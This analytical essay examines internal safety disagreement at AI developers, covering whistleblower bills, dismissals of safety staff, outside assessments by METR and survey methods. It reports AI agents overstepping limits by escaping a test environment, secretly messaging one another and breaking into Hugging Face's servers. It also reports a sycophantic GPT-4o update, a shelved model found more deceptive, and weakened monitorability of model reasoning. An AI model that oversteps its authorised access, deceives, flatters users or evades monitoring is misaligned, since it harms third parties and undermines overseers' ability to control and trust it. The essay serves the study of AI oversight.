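The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Existing federal laws protect people who report particular wrongs, such as securities fraud, but a company can release a dangerous model without committing any of these wrongs. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and members of the House introduced a matching bill.

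The bill is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide, whatever their job. They could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The last category matters most for safety review because it would cover a danger that managers knew about and were legally free to ignore.

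Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. She could get her job back with double the pay she had lost. Employers couldn't make her sign these rights away or force her into private arbitration, which often keeps such disputes secret. Like SB 53, though, the bill wouldn't protect her if she took her concerns to the press.

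Even this bill would do little for people who stay silent for milder reasons. An engineer who fears a bad review or an awkward meeting is unlikely to sue her employer, and a colleague who assumes someone else has mentioned a failed test has suffered no retaliation. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

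## Cases of internal safety disagreement, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, several people have left AI developers after disagreeing with them about safety, and others have lost their jobs in disputed circumstances. Most of the public cases come from OpenAI. This may be because its staff disagree more than staff elsewhere, or because journalists watch it more closely and its former employees are more willing to talk.

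### The departures of 2024

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team after they left. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". More resignations followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that about 30 people at the company had worked on the long-term dangers of advanced AI and that only about 16 were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

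Kokotajlo said these people had been "individually giving up", not acting together. He couldn't speak for all of them, but suspected most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AI that could do most human work and wasn't ready for the consequences. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial.

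Leaders seem to have known about most of these concerns and overruled them. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had publicly promised Leike's team a fifth of its computing power, so its leaders almost certainly knew what worried him. But he was objecting to the company's priorities rather than to a particular test result, so it is hard to judge who was right. Goldman notes that prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, thought such fears were overblown. If they were right, OpenAI's leaders were right to overrule Leike.

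Resignations also change the makeup of the group that stays. Suppose 15 of the 30 researchers thought the company was moving too fast, and 12 of them were among the 14 who left. The doubters would shrink from half the group to 3 of the remaining 16, although nobody had changed their mind. Executives would then hear much less disagreement and might think the problem had gone away.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their claim that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". In the full text, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted, they asked companies to:

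- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop withholding money that critics have already earned
- give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

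The first request was prompted by Kelsey Piper's report in Vox a few weeks earlier that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel former employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms.

Six of the 13 signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signers with the most current knowledge of the company were therefore the least willing to criticise it openly. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the theory of reputational silence, since former employees have less left to lose by speaking.

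### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gave an unusually frank account of how it had decided to release the update.

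OpenAI had checked the update with automated tests, hands-on trials by expert testers, and an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who kept the old one. The automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the automated and A/B results over these testers' impressions, and later said that this was the wrong call.

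The favourable results were weaker evidence than they looked. None of the tests that OpenAI relied on for the launch measured flattery, and the A/B test mainly showed whether people liked the answers, which they often do when the answers flatter them. OpenAI had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it had in effect trained the model to please users and then treated their approval as a sign that the model was ready. OpenAI thinks that training on these ratings also weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check.

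An invented example shows how much weight the testers' unease deserved. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 9. Users approve of 80% of updates whether they flatter or not, so their approval leaves the odds where they were. The testers say that something feels off with 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones, so their unease triples the odds:

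1/9 × 0.6/0.2 = 1/3

The chance of a fault has risen from 10% to 25%. That would justify spending a week finding out what had bothered the testers, but not abandoning the update.

This case mixes two of the three kinds of failure. The testers voiced a vague concern, and the company overruled it. None of the hands-on testers identified the specific hazard, flattery, and some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. Yet OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying whether users might come to depend on the model emotionally. A tester who thought the model felt odd and a researcher who knew why a flattering model could be dangerous might have recognised the hazard by talking to each other. That would make it a small hidden profile, although OpenAI hasn't released enough detail to confirm this.

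The testers at OpenAI did speak up, so encouraging them to do so would have changed little. They lacked a way to turn an impression into a question that the company could test. The NASA engineers who delayed the shuttle launch in 2009 had such a way, because more work on the valves could show whether they were right. A reviewer at OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for the ten answers that bothered them most, then checked whether the old model gave similar ones.

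OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good. Objectors can cite that promise, at least in principle. This account comes from OpenAI, which didn't disclose how many testers objected, how strongly they felt, or who made the final decision, so "slightly off" may be a fair summary of what the testers reported or a softened one.

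### Three dismissals in the autumn of 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The events behind the dismissals began in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluation organisation OpenAI had brought in.

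Korbak and Balesni also worked on *monitorability*, which is how well people or software can follow what a model is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check it for signs of misbehaviour. If a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning internally, developers have less to read. On 1 September, The Information reported on a technique of this kind in OpenAI's Astra model. Senator Blumenthal wrote in a 9 September letter to OpenAI, released by his office (2026), that the company had acknowledged that Astra would be less monitorable.

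A week after their dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking the material for The Information's article and said the article had damaged their own efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor.

The three gave different accounts of why they lost their jobs. The table combines their letter with the posts described in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

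| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the company gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitorability, and contact with METR | How he communicated with METR (given verbally, not in writing) | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases | She had accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting work, asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |
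| Balesni | Tests of model behaviour, monitorability, and talks with other companies | Not stated in the letter | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and checked with his managers |

OpenAI first said on 1 October that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they published their letter, it added that it had investigated thoroughly and that they had broken "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It also said the breach went beyond what the three had disclosed, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports.

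ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. Balesni, however, wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

### Why the public record doesn't settle the cause

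Part of the dispute is about what the rules were. OpenAI called its policies clear. Korbak and colleagues said that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that the company was developing its policies as it went along, and that they had stayed within the working norms of the time. Both accounts could be partly true, because a written policy can be clear even when everyone, including managers, ignores it during an emergency.

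The other part is about motive, and at least three explanations are possible. OpenAI may have dismissed the researchers for serious breaches that it would have punished in anyone. It may have used minor breaches as a pretext to remove people it found troublesome. Or it may have found real breaches that it would have forgiven in less troublesome employees.

Almost everything the two sides have said in public fits all three explanations. A company would say it had dismissed people for mishandling information whether it had acted properly or was covering up a reprisal. Researchers would deny wrongdoing whether they had done nothing wrong, had broken a rule without realising it, or had something to hide. Even the differences between the reasons Korbak and Wang report are weak evidence, since three people can each commit a different breach.

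The most useful evidence would be a comparison with other employees. OpenAI's explanation would be much more believable if it had dismissed a product manager for sharing a similar document with a supplier, and much less believable if several people had shared similar documents with METR and kept their jobs. OpenAI could make this comparison from its own records, but outsiders can't. The company has some legitimate reasons to stay quiet, such as protecting employees' privacy and preparing for a possible lawsuit.

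Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had written a memo criticising the company's security against theft. According to the blogger Zvi's summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI accused him of leaking, and that he had only sent a planning document, with the sensitive parts removed, to three outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

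The other dismissal became public in February 2026. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

It's tempting to see a pattern here, but safety staff are supposed to object to things. Suppose 60% of them raise a serious objection in any given year, and the company dismisses people at three separate times for entirely unrelated reasons. If it dismisses one person each time, the chance that all three had recently objected is

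0.6³ ≈ 22%

That would happen fairly often by chance. Journalists are also more likely to report the dismissal of someone who had objected, so the reported cases would look like a pattern even more often. The sequence "she objected, and then they fired her" is therefore weaker evidence in a safety team than it would be in an accounts department, though this doesn't clear OpenAI.

The safety concern behind the dismissals is easier to classify than the dismissals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said publicly that the monitorability of models' written reasoning was fragile and getting worse, so the people in charge knew about the danger. In their letter, the three urged developers not to do anything that would reduce monitorability further. If OpenAI had already rejected that advice, this was an overruled concern. But they didn't describe a particular decision on which they had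 been overruled, and they said that until that week they could disagree openly and raise safety concerns. The publicly visible dispute is about what employees may share with outside experts.

### How a dismissal can silence other people

Korbak and colleagues worried that their dismissal had made their former coworkers at OpenAI afraid to speak. The dismissal could have had this effect even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, because employees respond to what they think happened.

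The security researcher from the earlier example expected to gain $1,000 from voicing her doubt. Suppose losing her job would be as bad for her as losing $500,000. Before the dismissals, she thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a serious objection would get her fired, so the expected loss was $500 and she spoke up. Afterwards she puts the chance at 1 in 200, so the expected loss is $2,500 and she keeps quiet. She can still think her company is almost certainly telling the truth, because even a small doubt is enough to deter her when she could lose so much.

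Vague explanations make this worse. If staff knew that the three had broken a specific rule, they could follow it and keep objecting. Staff who know only that the company found a "breach of trust" have to guess what counts as one, and a careful person will avoid anything that might. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could do that without discussing anyone's case, and it would benefit whichever side is right about the dismissals.

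There is little direct evidence of how OpenAI's staff reacted. People who stop raising concerns don't usually say so, and the three researchers no longer worked there when they wrote their letter. Wang told remaining employees that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next", which might discourage some of them from doing so. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to back out of its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company. That has not happened so far, and in November OpenAI announced the first phase of the programme.

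David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also announced his resignation that week, in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that the company's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that developers need the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that Robinson called the company's culture "broken" in an interview a week after the essay.

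Robinson's complaint about pace matters even if nobody at OpenAI fears reprisals. A team that has to go straight from one safety report to the next will probably find fewer hazards. It may also raise fewer of those it finds, just as appeals judges with more cases dissent less often. The remedy would be more staff or fewer launches, and a new reporting line would do little.

### When OpenAI stopped

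OpenAI also paused its own work several times in these months. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

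These decisions are evidence against the simple view that OpenAI's managers ignore any safety finding that gets in the way of a product, because someone there delivered bad news about an important product and the company acted on it. News of the shelved model came three days before news of the dismissals. The two events are compatible, since a company can take its test results seriously and still punish people for what they tell outsiders.

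No published account appears to credit internal dissent for any of these decisions. OpenAI and the press attribute the September pause to an incident, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to tests. Dissent may still have played a part, because people have to judge whether test results are bad enough to stop a release. Someone may have argued for days that these were, or everyone may have agreed within minutes. In either case, a company that announces a pause has a reason to credit its procedures, because crediting a lone employee who won an argument would imply that the procedures nearly failed.

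In the GPT-4o case in 2025, the objectors had only an impression to set against favourable numbers, and they were overruled. In 2026 the safety staff had unfavourable numbers and a company standard to compare them with, and the model was not released. This fits the idea that a concern is easier to act on when it refers to a standard the company has already set. But executives also had more reason to be cautious than in 2025, when the problem was a chatbot that flattered people. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers and a senator was asking detailed questions about Astra.

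### Disagreeing in public at Anthropic

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead without acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, then wrote on X that Coxon was "correct", and added: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that the episode drew a broader response from members of Congress than earlier warnings by AI company staff had.

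Hubinger's post is some evidence that people at Anthropic can disagree openly. He used his own name to agree with a man who had just accused their employer of recklessness, whereas the four people who signed the 2024 letter while working at OpenAI all did so anonymously. A junior colleague who saw Hubinger's post might reasonably conclude that a similar remark wouldn't end her career.

However, this is only one post, by a well-known researcher whom Anthropic would find hard to replace. Hubinger may also have taken less risk than it seems, because Anthropic's leaders have often said that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and an employee who repeats this is agreeing with them. Objecting to the launch of a particular model the week before its release would be a better test. It also isn't clear how much of Coxon's accusation Hubinger meant to endorse, since a person can believe that AI might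 kill everyone and still think that Anthropic is behaving responsibly.

Coxon objected to the strategy of whole companies. Anthropic's leaders had certainly heard the argument that they were taking part in a dangerous race, but they carried on because they thought this was better than leaving the race to others. That makes his complaint an overruled concern. Better internal procedures would probably not have kept him, because he objected to what the company was doing, not to how it reviewed its models.

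*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a staff statement published two months earlier, raises a similar difficulty. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down automated AI research if necessary. Korbak and colleagues put the number of signers from OpenAI at 394. Compared with the 13 signers of 2024, that might look like a large increase in dissent.

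But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement, as did Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *1,200 AI workers call for a slowdown* (2026). An engineer who signed was agreeing with her bosses and asking the government, not her employer, to act. The statement shows that worry about the pace of AI development is widespread and respectable at these companies, but not whether the same engineer would tell her manager to delay an imminent launch.

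### The cases that nobody hears about

All of these cases became public because something went wrong or someone left. An employee who raises a concern and persuades her manager has no reason to call a journalist, and her company's lawyers would probably not want her to. Successful dissent is therefore much harder to find than failed dissent, and the public cases make developers look less responsive than they are.

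The distortion could be large. Suppose that staff at a developer raise 200 serious concerns in a year, and that managers act on 150 and overrule 50. Suppose also that five of the overruled concerns reach the press, usually because somebody resigns, but only one of the successful ones does.

| | Concerns raised | Reported in the press |
|---|---|---|
| Managers acted on it | 150 | 1 |
| Managers overruled it | 50 | 5 |

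Managers gave way to their staff three times out of four, but a newspaper reader would see them overruling staff five times out of six. With different numbers, the same six news stories could come from a company that overrules nearly everyone, so they are very weak evidence of whether a company usually overrules its staff.

The public knows about the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off only because OpenAI ignored them and regretted it. If the company had listened, it would have delayed a routine update by a week or two, fixed the flattery, and had no reason to publish anything about the episode.

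## Outside assessments and surveys of staff

Resignations and leaks give the public a skewed picture of how a developer reviews its models. An *outside assessor*, an independent organisation with access to the developer's models or safety claims, can also look at reviews that caused no dispute. The nonprofit METR did much of this work in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside developers, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessor that works with four companies can compare them, which an employee of one company can't do.

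### Agreement for different reasons

Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, where a model has aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it was wrong. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low.

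In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

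A hypothetical example shows why the reasons matter even when the verdicts agree. Suppose a model can cause a catastrophe only if it is capable enough, its training has given it harmful aims, and the safeguards fail. The company trusts its training and safeguards, so it gives harmful aims and safeguard failure a 1 in 10 chance each. The assessor sees little evidence either way and gives each a 1 in 2 chance.

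| | Chance that it is capable enough | Company's estimate of the risk | Assessor's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| A later model | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 40 |

The company and the assessor might both approve today's model, in which case a review that collected only their verdicts would record no disagreement. They would probably disagree sharply about the later model. If the company learns the assessor's reasons now, it has time to improve its safeguards before it depends on them.

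The review had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing. Its feedback led to minor wording changes and some improvement in METR's methodology but did not change METR's conclusions.

Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Those examples were already in the internal report, so its reviewers could have read them. If an engineer had softened a finding before it reached the internal report, METR would have had no way to know.

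### Finding what nobody had noticed

Outsiders can help to uncover hazards even before they start work. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found the set in August because they were gathering material for METR, an outside organization, though Anthropic might have found the fourth case anyway. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

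The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a problem in its own tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. In 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on this in August. An employee with the same result would have had to persuade her managers before the public heard about it. But the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time, so the outside test also created some of the danger.

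Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports another example. METR tested how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found gaps with the help of deep access. OpenAI then extended its monitoring coverage.

None of these cases depended on a frightened employee deciding to speak up. They support doing more outside testing, but they don't show how much employees hold back.

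### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI invited METR to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been sending each other messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Only one or two agents were previously thought to have been responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

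It is unclear how much of this OpenAI had already worked out. Its own investigation was still going on while METR's team was there, and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's. Both reports came out on 26 August. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

The investigators got more evidence by pointing out problems with what they had. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. In their first report, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back. They pointed out gaps in their second report, and OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. A decision red team inside a company would be much more useful if it could get more evidence this way. Even so, the investigators ended up with about 1,300 very long transcripts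 and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

OpenAI also decided what the investigators would cover. It set the dates and excluded its own investigation process and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators established a good deal about what the agents did, but it wasn't their job to find out what the staff had known, which matters most for Sunstein's argument. According to OpenAI, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI noticed anything in those six days, or perhaps someone saw something odd and assumed that a colleague was dealing with it.

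According to The Decoder, METR wants broader terms for future investigations, with investigators able to interview staff, read complete transcripts, run every model involved and check how often similar behaviour occurred in training. Of these, interviews are the most likely to reveal concerns that staff have not raised.

### What outsiders have to lose

METR's researchers don't depend on OpenAI for promotions, but METR does need OpenAI to invite it back. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged worrying that their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting and editing it. They stand by their conclusions, but this is the reputational influence that Sunstein describes,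 and it affected people who had never worked for OpenAI.

A developer's choice of assessors can skew the results even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five assessors put the same risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and the developer invites back only the two with the lowest figures. If those two give the same figures again, the average published estimate falls from 3% to 1.5%.

Anthropic's treatment of METR hasn't fit that pattern so far. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that a February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and in October Anthropic gave METR far more access than before.

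Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's new arrangement with METR as "employee-like access". METR is to publish its results, and Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

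The first results, in November, show how much difference that makes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with a written threshold, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

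| METR's work | What it could see | What the company could do | What the company kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident (August) | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Redact anything non-public | Some figures, and all but 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning |
| Anthropic's misalignment argument (October) | The internal risk report | Veto or redact | Nothing |
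| How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research (November) | Extensive internal data | Redact anything non-public | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic had the strongest power over the October review and didn't use it, probably because a review of one report contained little that was secret. Once METR could see more, Anthropic had more to protect. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason but also a commercially convenient one. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them, but readers have to trust its judgment.

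Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, isn't really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded assessors to the officials who sometimes work inside banks, but those officials have legal authority. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

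The criticism of METR's authority seems right, since METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a model. The social ties are also a problem, and sharing an office could strengthen them, because people conform more to a group they feel they belong to. But METR has repeatedly published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. An assessor with no ties to the field would be more independent but might know too little to notice what was missing.

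Another difficulty would remain even with better terms. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature. An auditor checks claims against a standard, but developers don't yet make claims about the loss of control over AI that anyone can cleanly check, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. If she is right, an outside assessor currently provides one more expert opinion, which is most useful when other experts can see the evidence behind it.

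### What employees can tell an assessor

Embedded assessors could hear about concerns that never reach a report. An engineer who doesn't want to contradict her manager in a meeting may answer when a METR researcher asks which tests went badly. She would still be taking a risk. OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been its technical contact for METR and, whatever the reason, that could make the engineer more careful.

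The protocols OpenAI announced in November for such conversations should help if they are clear, because an engineer could then check whether she may answer a question before she does. They would help less if they required a manager to choose whom the assessors met or to sit in on the conversation.

### What employees told Axios

Later that month, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some employees feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several said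 executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It also said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company disputed in its reply that employees are worried.

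Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, including some outside the companies. That is enough to establish that a debate exists, but it can't show how common each view is at companies with thousands of employees, especially as alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist.

Her account gives mixed evidence on whether people stay silent about their concerns. People who are debating whether to train new models are voicing their doubts. But the complaint that executives are out of touch could mean that executives have heard the concerns and disagree, or that nobody has explained the concerns to them plainly.

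### What a survey would need to ask

A survey could measure how many employees hold back concerns, which interviews with a few dozen people can't do. The NRC's surveys are a useful model because the agency asked its staff similar questions for years and the results became public. Before deciding what to fix, a developer would need figures from its own staff as well as AIWI's general claim about the industry.

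A headline figure from a staff survey is almost useless without the response rate. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 employees, 400 reply, and 40 of those say they withheld a safety concern in the past year. That is 10% of the people who replied, but the figure for the whole company could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the other 600 withheld a concern, to 64%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who don't trust the company may be the least willing to fill in its survey.

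People may also lie, even in a survey that promises anonymity. Survey researchers have a neat way to reduce this problem. Each employee privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession or a coin toss, but about half the employees will say "yes" because of the coin. If p is the share who really withheld a concern and 56% of all answers are "yes", then

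0.56 = 0.5 + 0.5p

so p is 12%. The coin adds a lot of noise. With 400 replies, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the method would be no use for a safety team of 20.

A survey of this kind would still not show whether employees are silent about the things that worry them most. A developer could learn more by comparing several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | If most worried employees stay silent | If most of them object and lose |
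|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers compared with signed ones | Much more worry in the anonymous answers | Similar answers |
| Records of safety reviews | Few objections | Many objections, with replies |
| Executives' guesses about what employees think | Too optimistic | Roughly right |
| People who leave | They had never raised their concerns | They can point to a memo or a meeting |
| Interviews by outside assessors | Facts missing from the reports | Known facts that people weigh differently |

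Comparing survey results with executives' guesses takes little effort and is probably underrated. Before a survey, the chief executive writes down what share of the safety staff she thinks would delay the next release. If she guesses 10% and the anonymous answer is 50%, she has learned that many of them aren't telling her what they think. If she guesses 50% and plans to release the model anyway, encouraging more people to speak up is unlikely to change her mind.

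Employees could also speak openly about the pace of AI, as some of their bosses do, but stay silent about a colleague's weak evaluation. A survey should therefore ask about specific acts, such as leaving a failed test out of a summary. An assessor could then ask ten engineers what they knew that the final report on the last model didn't mention.

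## A review procedure, its costs and a worked example

A developer can ask its engineers, before a release as well as after it, what a report leaves out, and can build the rest of its review around their answers. The procedure below does this for one release decision, uses twelve reviewers and takes about two weeks. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and some parts have much better support than others.

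| Step | Working day | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer writes a private judgment | 1–2 | Unvoiced concern |
| The chair circulates the facts and names who holds each one | 3 | Undiscovered hazard that shows only when people combine what they know |
| A decision red team of real doubters writes the case against release | 3–6 | Undiscovered hazard and unvoiced concern |
| The reviewers meet; junior people speak first and the executive last | 7 | Unvoiced concern |
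| Someone answers each material objection in writing | 8–9 | Concern that executives would overrule without understanding it |
| Unresolved dissent goes to the board before release | 10 | Overruled concern |
| The company compares objections with events | 6 and 12 months later | All three, in later reviews |
| An anonymous route stays open | Throughout | Unvoiced concern |

### Private judgments and named facts

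Each reviewer first writes a page without seeing anyone else's. She estimates the chance that the release would lead to serious harm and lists what she knows that others may not, including any test that failed, broke down or gave a result she logged as inconclusive. The engineer in the water utility example, who logged two successful attacks as inconclusive, would have to lie in answer to a direct question to keep them off the page, which is harder than leaving something out.

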